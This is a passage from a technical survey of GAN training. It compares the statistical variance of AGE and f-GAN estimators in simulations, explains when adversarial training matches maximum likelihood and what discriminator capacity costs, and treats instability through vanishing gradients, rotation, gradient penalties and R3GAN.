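The second problem is a fairer test. The data are normal with mean 1 and variance 1, and the generator is again $\theta z$, so it can adjust its scale but always has mean 0. The ideal scale is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for forward KL and 1 for reverse KL. At the forward-KL optimum, $\int p^{*2}/p_\theta\,dx$ is only 1.61, the ratio $p^*/p_\theta$ never exceeds 2.33, and all the variances in the formula are finite.

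With $n=100$ and $\lambda=1$, the forward-KL variance was 0.029 for AGE and 100.7 for f-GAN. That looks like overwhelming support for the theory, but the theory doesn't predict it. Since everything in this example is Gaussian, the formula can be evaluated, which gives for forward KL at $\lambda=1$:

| Contribution to $n$ times the variance | AGE | f-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's variance, passed through | 1.84 | 1.92 |
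| Generator's own sampling noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covariance from reusing generated samples | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.80 | 2.97 |

The predicted advantage of AGE is 6%. Dividing by 100 gives variances of 0.028 and 0.030. AGE's simulated value agrees with its prediction, and f-GAN's is more than 3,000 times too large. The mismatch persists as $\lambda$ grows, where the formula for f-GAN is $(0.75+2.22/\lambda)/n$:

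| $\lambda$, with $n=100$ | f-GAN, formula | f-GAN, simulated | AGE, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 100.7 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 54.8 | 0.0095 |
| 100 | 0.0077 | 14.1 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 2.29 | 0.0068 |

AGE's results fit f-GAN's formula better than f-GAN's own results do. The formula describes small errors around the right answer, and many f-GAN runs evidently never got near that answer. Shen and colleagues report in their appendix that f-GAN was much more sensitive to its settings and collapsed in some runs.

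This happens partly because every run began at $\theta=0.5$, where the generator is much too narrow. The balance equation for the forward-KL loss requires the fitted discriminator to weight the generated samples so that the weights average 1 and the weighted mean of $x^2$ equals the mean of $x^2$ among real samples, which is about 2. A weighted mean can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one generated sample must have $x^2\ge2$. At $\theta=0.5$ such a sample is at least 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, and about 63% of batches of 100 contain none. In those batches the loss has no minimum, and the discriminator's coefficients grow until the optimiser stops or hits a limit. The logistic loss still has a minimum there, because a minimum requires only some overlap between real and generated samples.

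More generated samples make this failure rarer, but they don't immediately fix f-GAN. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=1$, there is almost always a sample far enough out, yet the variance is still 18.2. The fit at the start then depends on a few extreme samples. At that stage of training, the generator's variance is less than half the data's, so the forward-KL discriminator has infinite asymptotic variance, even though it is well behaved at the end.

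The reverse KL results are better evidence for the efficiency theory. For large $\lambda$, the formula predicts variances of $0.5/n$ for AGE and $4.76/n$ for f-GAN. With $n=\lambda=1{,}000$, the simulated variances were 0.0005 and 0.0034. The AGE variance matches the prediction, while the f-GAN variance is somewhat lower than predicted but still nearly seven times AGE's, even with plenty of samples. f-GAN would need several times as much real data as AGE to get the same precision.

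Under JS, AGE's advantage in the wrong-mean problem was between 3% and 6% at every $\lambda$ above 1. A variance estimated from 500 repetitions has a standard error of about 6%, so no single comparison is convincing, but AGE did better in all six. With the original GAN loss, the choice of discriminator loss made very little difference here.

### Separate samples in practice

Shen and colleagues repeated both problems with independent generated samples for the two updates. In the wrong-mean problem, this reduced AGE's forward-KL variance at $n=100$ and $\lambda=1$ from 0.029 to 0.021, matching the value from the table of contributions without the covariance.

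In the Laplace problem with $\lambda=1$ and $n=100$, using separate samples raised AGE's variance from 0.088 to 0.225 under forward KL, from 0.060 to 0.145 under reverse KL and from 0.076 to 0.149 under JS. The paper concludes that the covariance terms tend to be positive, but these increases suggest that reusing samples cancelled some of the noise in this setting. For $\lambda$ of 100 or more, separate samples lowered AGE's variance in most cases. Separate samples simplify the theoretical comparison, but they don't reliably reduce variance when there are few generated samples.

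It also made the forward-KL f-GAN less stable. At $n=100$ and $\lambda=1$, the f-GAN's variance rose from 381 to 874 on Laplace data and from 100.7 to 703 in the wrong-mean problem, and many runs diverged or gave absurd estimates. Shen and colleagues suspect that the exponential in its loss is the cause. The problem disappears with enough samples. At $n=\lambda=1{,}000$ in the wrong-mean problem, its variance was 0.0008, close to the 0.00075 that the formula predicts.

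### What changed between repetitions

Each of the 500 repetitions drew new real data and new random inputs, but all started from the same value of $\theta$ and trained for 100 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.5. Within each comparison, AGE and f-GAN differed only in the discriminator's loss, so the experiments establish that this loss can change how much repeated runs differ. Statistical inefficiency accounts for a large part of the change under reverse KL, while failed fits account for nearly all of it under forward KL.

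Neither result carries over directly to deep GANs. The simulated generators have one parameter and their discriminators have three, and fitting the discriminator is a convex problem, so two runs on the same samples would reach the same solution. Deep networks start from random weights and can reach different solutions even when the samples don't change.

Most image studies change only the seed between runs, which also hides part of the effect that the theory describes. An unrepresentative set of real samples pushes every run in the same direction, so it causes a shared bias rather than a spread between runs. In the wrong-mean problem under reverse KL, the predicted gap between variances of $0.5/n$ and $4.76/n$ at large $\lambda$ comes entirely from the real samples. If Shen and colleagues had kept one data set and redrawn only the random inputs, both variances would have gone to zero as $\lambda$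 grew, and the less efficient method would have looked as repeatable as the more efficient one.

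## When adversarial training matches maximum likelihood, and what a larger discriminator costs

AGE beats f-GAN in the wrong-mean problem only because no setting of that generator reproduces the data. Shen and colleagues prove that when a generator can reproduce the data and the methods use the same discriminator class, AGE and the f-GANs for forward KL, reverse KL, JS and squared Hellinger all have the same asymptotic variance.

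The family of distributions an image generator can produce almost certainly doesn't include the data distribution. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) gave the first asymptotic analysis of the original GAN, using equal numbers of real and generated samples. It calls a family that does include the data distribution "a very special case, which is of no interest". This case is still useful for measuring how much precision adversarial training loses, because maximum likelihood then has the lowest asymptotic variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach.

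### Why the divergences agree

When the generator is close to the data, $u=p_\theta/p^*$ is close to 1 and a Taylor expansion of $f$ around 1 is accurate. The constant term is $f(1)=0$. The linear term averages to zero because both densities integrate to 1. What remains is

$$D_f(p^*,p_\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{f''(1)}{2}\int\frac{(p_\theta(x)-p^*(x))^2}{p^*(x)}\,dx .$$

The integral is the chi-squared divergence, and the choice of $f$ affects only the constant in front, which is $\frac12$ for both KL divergences and $\frac14$ for squared Hellinger and twice JS. In the two-outcome example, forward KL was 39% larger than reverse KL when the model's probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. When they are 0.52 and 0.48, both KL divergences are 0.00080, and squared Hellinger and twice JS are both 0.00040.

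This expansion isn't a complete proof, because a GAN follows a fitted discriminator and never computes the divergence. Shen and colleagues therefore work out the discriminator's noise separately. When the match is perfect, $r=1$ everywhere, so the differences in variance between discriminator losses described in Theorem 11 disappear. The slope of $\ln r$ is also zero, so the generator's sampling noise and its covariance with the discriminator's error both vanish. The divergence still scales the generator's gradient by $f''(1)$, but it scales the curvature by the same amount, and the two factors cancel.

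The result applies only to the end of training, when the generator is near the data. A forward-KL discriminator can still fail to fit earlier, while the generator is far away.

### Estimating the mean of a Gaussian

Suppose the data are normal with unknown mean $\mu_0$ and variance 1 in each direction, and the generator adds a shift $\theta$ to standard normal noise $z$. The true log ratio is linear in $x$, so a linear discriminator $D(x)=\psi_0+\psi_1^\top x$ can represent it for every $\theta$. Maximum likelihood estimates $\mu_0$ by the sample mean $\bar x$, which has variance $1/n$ in each direction.

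The adversarial estimate has an equally simple form. The generator moves every sample along $\psi_1$, so training stops when $\psi_1=0$. By the balance equation for the discriminator, this happens exactly when the real and generated samples have the same mean. If the noise vectors stay fixed during training, the result is

$$\hat\theta=\bar x-\bar z,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac1n+\frac1m=\frac1n\Big(1+\frac1\lambda\Big).$$

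Shen and colleagues derive the factor $1+1/\lambda$ for AGE from their general theorem, but the short argument holds at any sample size and for all the discriminator losses considered so far. Noise-contrastive estimation has the same factor when its noise has the same distribution as the data. The $1/\lambda$ term comes entirely from the generated samples, so using more computation to generate more of them can remove it.

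### The logistic location model

Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2022), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, tested the same prediction on a less convenient distribution, the logistic, which is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Only its centre was unknown. This was a first test before they used an economic model as the generator, one that is easy to simulate but has no usable likelihood. For the logistic test, their discriminator had two parameters and could represent the true ratio.

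For this problem, maximum likelihood has an asymptotic variance of 3, so its standard deviation multiplied by $\sqrt n$ is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. The same quantity for the adversarial estimator should be $\sqrt6\approx2.45$ when there are as many generated samples as real ones. Kaji and colleagues closely reproduced both figures in 500 replications with 300 real and 300 generated samples.

Raising the number of generated samples to 3,000 lowered the standard deviation to 2.00. The paper gives 1.94 as the theoretical value, but its formula gives $\sqrt{3\times1.1}\approx1.82$. The simulated value is 10% above that, about three times the expected sampling error for 500 replications. At $n=300$, the additional samples therefore reduced the standard deviation less than the asymptotic formula predicts.

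A discriminator that is too simple loses some efficiency. With a linear discriminator, training would again only match the two means. The variance of a logistic distribution is $\pi^2/3\approx3.29$, so the standard deviation at equal sample sizes would be 2.57 instead of 2.45. Kaji and colleagues prove more generally that using a logistic regression on the raw data as the discriminator makes the adversarial estimator equivalent to the simulated method of moments, an older technique that tunes a model until chosen averages match those in the data.

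### A discriminator built from the score

To get the efficiency of maximum likelihood in general, the discriminator needs the right features. These are the components of the *score*, $S(\theta;x)=\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x)$, which measures how the log density at $x$ changes with each generator parameter. Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ at which the average score over the data is zero. If $\theta$ is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the correct value $\theta^*$, then

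$$\ln r(x)\approx(\theta^*-\theta)^\top S(\theta^*;x),$$

with an error of order $1/n$. Near the solution, the ideal discriminator is therefore a linear combination of scores.

Shen and colleagues use this in a procedure they call local GAN. It first trains an ordinary AGE generator for a starting estimate $\hat\theta$. It then replaces each real and generated sample with its score at $\hat\theta$, fits a linear discriminator to the scores with logistic loss, and continues training the generator. The final variance is $1+1/\lambda$ times that of maximum likelihood.

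Local GAN needs a generator family that contains the data distribution, a starting estimate with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, and a score that can be computed or estimated to the same accuracy. The last requirement rules out most real generators. It also leaves little practical reason to use the method, since anyone who can compute the score can usually maximise the likelihood directly. Le Cam's classical one-step estimator also reaches the maximum-likelihood variance, with a single Newton step from the same starting estimate. Local GAN is therefore better understood as a proof that adversarial training can be statistically efficient than as a practical method.

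Under the conditions of Shen and colleagues' theorem, a larger discriminator class doesn't increase the variance, at least to leading order, although they say it may. Near a perfect match, the fitted discriminator depends on how much the averages of its features $g$ differ between real and generated samples. The generator's gradient combines these differences with the same coefficients that a least-squares regression would use to predict the score from $g$. If the class contains $\ln r$ for every $\theta$ near $\theta^*$, the score is a combination of the features, so the regression predicts it perfectly and any other features have no effect. The variance is therefore again $1+1/\lambda$ times that of maximum likelihood. Kaji and colleagues get the same factor for any sufficiently rich discriminator.

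This argument keeps the number of features fixed while $n$ grows. It does not cover a discriminator with as many parameters as there are images, which is where the drawbacks of a larger discriminator appear.

### The cost of capacity

Biau and colleagues prove a bound that shows both sides of the trade-off. Suppose that for every generator, some available discriminator is within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal output probability. The JS divergence of the trained generator then exceeds the best attainable value by an amount of order

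$$\varepsilon^2+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

A larger discriminator reduces $\varepsilon$. But in the proof, the constant hidden in the second term grows roughly as the square root of the total number of network parameters, so the bound becomes useless when there are more parameters than samples. The bound also requires the density ratio to stay between two positive constants, which excludes generators that miss part of the data altogether.

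When Biau and colleagues increased the discriminator's depth from two layers to five in a one-dimensional simulation with 100,000 samples, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over 30 repetitions fell. With that much one-dimensional data, the second term was probably negligible, so the simulation shows the benefit of a larger discriminator but not the drawback.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows how far a distance measured on samples can be from the true distance. In its example, two sets of samples are drawn from the same Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, scaled so that a typical sample has length 1. The true distance is zero, but no sample occurs in both sets, so the JS divergence between the sets is $\ln 2$, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution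 into the other. It is also far from zero, because in high dimensions two independent samples are almost always about $\sqrt2$ apart. The Wasserstein distance between the sets is at least 1.1 unless the number of samples is exponential in $d$.

For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If two sets each contain 50,000 Gaussian samples of that dimension, even the closest of the 2.5 billion pairs is about 1.3 apart. A perfect generator would therefore score badly, while one that had memorised the training set would get a score near zero, even though its true Wasserstein distance from the data is above 1.

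Actual discriminators have limited capacity, which protects them from this problem. Arora and colleagues define the *neural net distance* between two distributions as the largest difference in average output that any network in the discriminator class can produce between them. For a class with $p$ parameters, about $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to constants and logarithms, are enough to estimate this distance to within $\varepsilon$. The proof bounds the sampling error for a single network, then extends the bound to a finite grid of networks dense enough to represent the whole class. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) shows that computing the distance directly from the samples achieves the *minimax* rate, the best worst-case rate possible for any estimator.

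The same theorem also implies that no discriminator in the class can detect a generator that produces only a fixed set of $p/\varepsilon^2$ samples from the target distribution, since none can distinguish those samples from the full distribution. More real data don't help, because the limit comes from the size of the discriminator.

This result shows that a GAN can lose very rare modes without any sign of failure in its training objective, but it doesn't explain the most familiar cases of mode collapse. With a million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million, about 500 times the number of images in CelebA. A random list of 100 million images would include every reasonably common type, so the theorem doesn't show that a discriminator of this size would fail to detect a missing digit or a missing cluster containing 10% of the data.

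*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposes a test to estimate how many distinct images a trained generator can produce. The test is based on the birthday paradox, the fact that among 23 people two probably share a birthday. If a batch of $s$ generated images often contains a duplicate, the generator probably has only about $s^2$ distinct outputs, so frequent duplicates among 500 images would suggest about 250,000 distinct images. The estimate can be much lower than the true number if the generator produces a few images very often, but that would also be a failure of the generator.

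### Discriminators designed for the generator

A discriminator overfits the samples if it is too strong and fails to detect missing modes if it is too weak. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, argue that both problems can be avoided because a discriminator only has to detect the differences between distributions that can arise within the generator family. They look for a small discriminator class that defines a distance which, for every generator in the family, is small only when the Wasserstein distance is also small.

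For Gaussians, a single unit of the form $\max(0,v^\top x+b)$ is enough as the discriminator. If all the variances are similar, the distance it measures is at least about $1/\sqrt d$ of the Wasserstein distance, and its sampling error is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations. Detecting a Wasserstein distance of one standard deviation therefore takes on the order of $d^2$ samples, rather than a number exponential in $d$.

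Bai and colleagues also cover exponential families, which have densities proportional to $e^{\theta^\top T(x)}$ for some fixed list of statistics $T$. Linear combinations of $T(x)$ are sufficient as discriminators for these families, and the distance they define is within constant factors of the square root of the KL divergence. The score in such a family is $T(x)$ minus its mean, so local GAN would use the same features.

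The most ambitious result covers generators that are invertible neural networks, whose distributions can have exponentially many modes. A discriminator with one more layer than the generator can detect missing modes with polynomially many samples. The guarantee is weaker when the real and generated distributions are close, because the distance the discriminator measures may be as small as the square of the Wasserstein distance between them.

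In experiments on synthetic data, the distance computed with the discriminator on fresh samples closely followed the true KL or Wasserstein distance. Bai and colleagues conclude that a GAN that minimised this distance would not lose modes. They conjecture that missing diversity on real images comes from poor optimisation rather than too little data. In further support, they cite anecdotal evidence that a freshly trained discriminator can often still tell a finished GAN's images from real ones.

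Another possible explanation for that observation is that the generator family doesn't contain the data distribution, although the theorems assume it does. In that case, a good discriminator will distinguish generated samples from real ones however well training has gone. Bai and colleagues infer from earlier work that invertible networks probably can't generate real image distributions. The synthetic experiments show that limited data don't make mode loss inevitable, but not how much of the mode loss on photographs is due to optimisation and how much to a misspecified generator.

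### Smoothing the samples

Another response to overfitting is to keep the discriminator flexible but blur the samples. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, start from the difference between the true JS divergence and the one that training minimises. An unrestricted discriminator can separate two finite sets of samples perfectly. Its values away from those samples are arbitrary, so its slope gives the generator no useful direction. The generator that minimises the sample objective maps its training inputs exactly onto the real samples, but the objective does not determine its output for new inputs.

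Sinn and Rawat attribute vanishing gradients mainly to this gap between the true and the sampled objective. They acknowledge that limited networks and incomplete training lessen the problem in practice.

Their remedy is to add random noise to every sample before it reaches the discriminator and to average over the noise. The ideal discriminator then has a formula:

$$c(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x-x_i)}{\sum_i K(x-x_i)+\sum_j K(x-\tilde x_j)},$$

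where $K$ is the density of the noise, the $x_i$ are real and the $\tilde x_j$ are generated. Each sum is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every sample and adds up the bumps. Substituting this formula into the GAN objective gives what Sinn and Rawat call Kernel GAN, which in its basic form has no discriminator to train.

The result then depends on the width of the bumps, or *bandwidth*. Sinn and Rawat found that very small bandwidths made training numerically unstable and very large ones sometimes produced a blurry average image. They got good results on a toy problem by gradually reducing the bandwidth from 0.8 to 0.025. They proved that the objective converges to the true one, apart from a small regularising term, if the bandwidth shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/k}$ in $k$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images $k$ is 3,072, so halving the bandwidth at that rate would take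 at least $2^{3072}$ times as much data.

Adding a little noise doesn't avoid the problem either. Arora and colleagues prove that if the noise is small compared with the distance between samples, the JS divergence between two noisy sets of $m$ samples from the same Gaussian still exceeds $\ln2-1/m$. Noise strong enough to make the sets overlap would also remove much of the detail in an image.

For colour photographs, Sinn and Rawat had to apply the kernel to features from a network trained against the generator, which reintroduced adversarial training. This version reached an Inception score of 4.22 on CIFAR-10, where higher scores indicate more recognisable and varied images. A competing kernel method with learned features reached 6.17, and real images scored 11.95. Sinn and Rawat had not tuned their settings, so the comparison probably understates what their method can do.

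### Drifting models

Kernel estimates of the density ratio returned in 2026 with *drifting models*, which generate an image in a single pass through a network. During training, each generated sample gets a target a short distance away, in the direction of nearby real samples and away from nearby generated ones. The generator then learns to produce the target instead. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth parameter $\tau$, the displacement is

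$$V(x)=\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_x\ln\frac{\hat p(x)}{\hat p_\theta(x)},$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat p_\theta$ are kernel density estimates from the current batch of real and generated samples. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Discriminative Geometry for Drifting Models*, prove that this update has the same gradient as one that raises the estimated log density ratio of each generated sample. In the terms used for AGE, it is the reverse-KL generator step, with every sample weighted equally and a kernel estimate in place of the trained discriminator.

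The equivalence holds only for the Gaussian kernel. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) points out that other common drifting fields need not be the gradient of any function, so not every drifting model minimises a KL divergence. *On the Wasserstein Gradient Flow Interpretation of Drifting Models* (2026) relates drifting to several other distances. *Gradient Flow Drifting* (2026) extends the kernel approach to divergences beyond KL.

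Drifting fails on raw pixels for much the same reason as Kernel GAN. Zhang and colleagues used the kernel estimate to classify CIFAR-10 images as real or generated and found that its accuracy stayed close to chance, even after they tuned the bandwidth. In a toy problem with 2 meaningful dimensions and 30 noise dimensions, the noise dominated the distances between samples, and the displacements pointed in disorganised directions.

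They solve this by measuring distances in the output of an encoder, a second network that they train with the logistic loss to separate real from generated samples. The kernel estimate is computed from scratch for each batch, while the encoder retains its training from earlier batches. This change lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 124.94 to 12.81, compared with 28.59 for a standard GAN with spectral normalisation. In shorter runs of up to 10,000 steps, the encoder alone reduced FID from 150.5 to 27.4, and capping the length of each displacement reduced it further to 21.6.

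The improvement suggests that carrying information from batch to batch matters a great deal. How a model carries it matters too, because adding a conventional discriminator output that also persisted between batches made the results much worse. The improvement doesn't show that kernels can replace adversarial training, because the encoder is effectively a discriminator.

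## Instability that remains with unlimited data

GAN training can fail even if every average in the objective is computed exactly. The generator's gradient can vanish, the two networks can circle a solution without reaching it, and generated samples can settle in the wrong places. Sampling noise can make these problems worse, but reducing it with more data or a less noisy discriminator loss doesn't fix them.

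### Vanishing gradients

In the example of two Gaussians a distance $\delta$ apart, the exact gradient of twice JS with respect to the generator's shift is −0.14 at $\delta=4$ and about −0.0004 at $\delta=8$. The generator therefore barely moves at $\delta=8$, even with an ideal discriminator and no sampling noise.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) argues that image GANs are an extreme case of this. A generator might turn a hundred random numbers into an image of several thousand, so its images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Real images probably lie close to such a surface too. Two surfaces like this normally overlap in a set of probability zero, much as two curves on a sheet of paper cross only at isolated points. There is then a perfect discriminator that outputs $c=1$ on real images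 and $c=0$ on generated ones, and is flat around almost all of them. This is true however close the surfaces are, and JS stays at its maximum of $\ln 2$ until they coincide.

Suppose a trained discriminator's output and slope are within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal. The gradient of $\ln(1-c)$ for one generated sample is the slope of $c$, at most $\varepsilon$, divided by $1-c$, at least $1-\varepsilon$, and multiplied by the sample's sensitivity to $\theta$. If the root mean square of that sensitivity is at most $M$, then

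$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_z[\ln(1-c(G_\theta(z)))]\big\| < \frac{M\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

A better discriminator therefore gives the generator a smaller gradient. If sampling noise were the cause of the instability, a better discriminator should help instead, because it would be less noisy.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a standard convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, probably too few to memorise the training images. This suggests that generated images differ systematically from real ones, but any consistent flaw in the generator would cause that, even if the argument about surfaces is wrong.

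Finite samples, the main cause according to Sinn and Rawat, may also contribute, but more data would remove only that cause.

### What the non-saturating loss trades

The non-saturating loss avoids this by replacing the JS weight, $r/(1+r)$, with $1/(1+r)$, which stays near 1 for obviously fake samples. In the Gaussian example, the gradient becomes −3.86 at $\delta=4$ and almost exactly −8 at $\delta=8$.

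Arjovsky and Bottou show that with an ideal discriminator this is the gradient of reverse KL minus twice JS. The weights match, since $1-r/(1+r)=1/(1+r)$. They say the minus sign seems like a fault because it pushes the two distributions apart. But the combined weight is positive everywhere, so every sample still moves towards higher $\ln r$ as long as the discriminator is accurate. A more serious problem is that the weight is tiny where $r$ is large, so the loss does little to recover a missing mode.

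The non-saturating loss can also make updates erratic. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the updates have infinite variance if the errors in the probability $c$ and in its slope are independent Gaussian noise at every point. This assumption is unrealistic, as they partly acknowledge. Gaussian noise around $c=0$ would make the probability negative half the time. The infinite variance comes from dividing by values of $c$ near zero, but in a real network the slope of $\ln c$ is $(1-c)\nabla_xD$, so the weight on $\nabla_xD$ never exceeds 1.

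Their measurements are more convincing than the theorem. With the generator frozen, the non-saturating gradient grew quickly and became more variable as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. Steps using these gradients made the samples noticeably worse. The gradients probably grew because $D$ keeps getting steeper after it separates the two sets perfectly.

### Rotation around the solution

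The two networks can also fail to settle because each one responds to the other's current parameters. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies this with a very simple GAN. All the data are at 0, the generator always outputs the single number $\theta$, and the discriminator is $D(x)=\psi x$. The solution is $\theta=\psi=0$.

The reverse-KL f-GAN is the easiest version to work out. Its discriminator loss, $e^{-D}$ on real samples plus $D$ on generated ones, is $1+\psi\theta$ here. The discriminator lowers $\psi\theta$ and the generator raises it. If both take a step of size $\eta$ at the same time,

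$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\psi,\qquad \psi_{\text{new}}=\psi-\eta\theta .$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2+\psi_{\text{new}}^2=(1+\eta^2)(\theta^2+\psi^2).$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps, even without randomness. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With $\eta=0.01$, the same amount of training takes 10,000 steps, and the distance grows 1.65-fold.

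The growth comes from overshooting. While $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator keeps lowering $\psi$, which pushes the generator left. The slope is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator moves past the data, and the same process happens in reverse on the other side.

Near the solution, the slope of the original GAN loss is half that of the reverse-KL loss, which gives a growth factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/4}$ per step and 3.5-fold growth over the same 1,000 steps. Forward KL behaves like reverse KL near the solution, and squared Hellinger behaves like the original GAN loss. The difference is only one of scale, and halving the learning rate for either KL loss would remove it. But an experiment that compares divergences at the same learning rate also compares different speeds of rotation. An optimiser that rescales its steps, such as Adam, should reduce this effect.

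Most GANs update the two networks in turn. In the linear version of the example, this keeps $\theta^2+\psi^2+\eta\theta\psi$ exactly constant, so training follows an ellipse forever. Mescheder and colleagues also found that using different learning rates for the two networks, as Heusel and colleagues recommend, doesn't make training converge here. The proof by Heusel and colleagues assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously with $\theta$, but in this example there is no best discriminator unless $\theta=0$.

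Real images don't all lie at one point, but the important feature of the example is that the data fill none of the space around them. Data on a thin surface share this feature, and the discriminator can keep a slope perpendicular to that surface without increasing its loss, even when the generator is perfect. For distributions with ordinary densities, however, an earlier proof guarantees convergence from starting points near the equilibrium, under suitable assumptions and with a small enough learning rate.

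Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every real and generated sample spreads out the two points, and Mescheder and colleagues prove that training then converges. From their formula for the original GAN loss, simultaneous steps converge when the learning rate is below $2\sigma^2$, which is 0.02 for $\sigma=0.1$. The learning rate may therefore have to be very small if the noise is small. The added noise stabilises training because it makes the real and generated distributions overlap, which the random errors in a minibatch gradient don't do.

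### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty removes the leftover slope directly. Mescheder and colleagues propose two versions, which they call $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$R_1=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_{p^*}\big[\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2\big],\qquad R_2=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb E_{p_\theta}\big[\|\nabla_xD(x)\|^2\big].$$

The discriminator adds one of these to its loss. In the one-point example both equal $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the discriminator's step becomes

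$$\psi_{\text{new}}=\psi-\eta\theta-\eta\gamma\psi .$$

The last term shrinks $\psi$ at every step, like friction on a pendulum. For $\gamma<2$, the distance from the solution changes by an average factor of $\sqrt{1-\eta\gamma+\eta^2}$ per step, so simultaneous training converges when $\gamma>\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, a penalty of $\gamma=0.2$ reduces the distance to under 1% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. With $\gamma=0.05$, the distance still grows about 12-fold over the same number of steps.

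Under the general theorem by Mescheder and colleagues, training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small enough. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. It also uses exact averages. Mescheder and colleagues leave finite samples and generators that cannot match this distribution to future work.

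The penalty has to pull the discriminator's slope towards zero. The Wasserstein GAN instead limits how steep the discriminator can be, and a popular variant, WGAN-GP, penalises slopes that differ from 1. Neither always converges in the one-point example with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step. WGAN-GP still does well on images, so failure in the example doesn't imply failure in practice. Mescheder and colleagues don't explain why it does well. In their image experiments, which included all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, while training with $R_1$ was stable.

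### The isolated-points model

An analysis with a single data point can only show whether the generator reaches it. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to many points. The data and the generator's output are both finite sets of points with fixed probabilities, and the generator moves its points freely. The discriminator is a weighted sum of kernels, which are bumps of width $\sigma$, with a penalty on the size of its weights. The data points are so far apart relative to $\sigma$ that at most one of them influences each generated point. Every update uses all the points, so there is no minibatch noise.

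Whether nearby generated points converge to a data point depends on the data point's *excess mass*, which is its probability minus the total probability of those generated points. If the excess is positive, they converge to it. If it is negative and there are at least two of them, they can't all settle there, because the discriminator detects over-production and pushes them away.

This doesn't necessarily cure mode collapse, because the points may not move far. Becker and colleagues prove that surplus generated points can settle in a stable arrangement around the data point, at a distance proportional to $\sigma$. Small disturbances don't dislodge them, and other data points are left without generated points. A generated point far from all other points can also keep moving away in a straight line at constant speed, because the discriminator has learned to classify the places the point has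 just left as fake.

Becker and colleagues ran simulations with 4 data points in two dimensions and 10 in ten dimensions, with 100 trials for each kernel width. Narrow kernels often produced runaway points, and at very small widths the generated points could end up further from the data than they started. Very wide kernels gave slow convergence and large oscillations. The trials started from different random positions, so repeated runs can end differently without any noise in the gradients.

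Generated points in a real GAN share the parameters $\theta$, so they can't move freely. *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge* (2022) argues that this adds another source of instability. It splits the generator's update into choosing a target for each sample and fitting the network to those targets. The fitting step pushes each sample toward its own target, although only the overall distribution matters, and the paper argues that this step alone can make a GAN diverge.

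### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tackle lost modes and rotation together. Their model, R3GAN, uses an existing *relativistic* loss, which scores real and generated samples in pairs. The discriminator minimises the average of

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-[D(x)-D(G_\theta(z))]}\big),$$

and the generator maximises it. With an ordinary loss, a generator may only need to push its samples just past a single boundary between real and fake, and they can all cross at the same place. The relativistic loss compares each generated sample with real ones from across the data. Earlier work proved that its landscape has no local minima corresponding to lost modes, while the ordinary loss has exponentially many.

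A good landscape doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach the solution. In the one-point example, the relativistic loss differs from the original GAN loss only by a constant, so the parameters rotate in the same way during training. Huang and colleagues prove that adding $R_1$ or $R_2$ gives local convergence, under much the same assumptions as Mescheder and colleagues' theorem.

They tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common modes. A separate classifier counted how many modes each generator produced and estimated the reverse KL between the generated and real mode frequencies:

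| Loss | Penalties | Modes found | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | diverged | – |
| Original | $R_1$ only | diverged | – |

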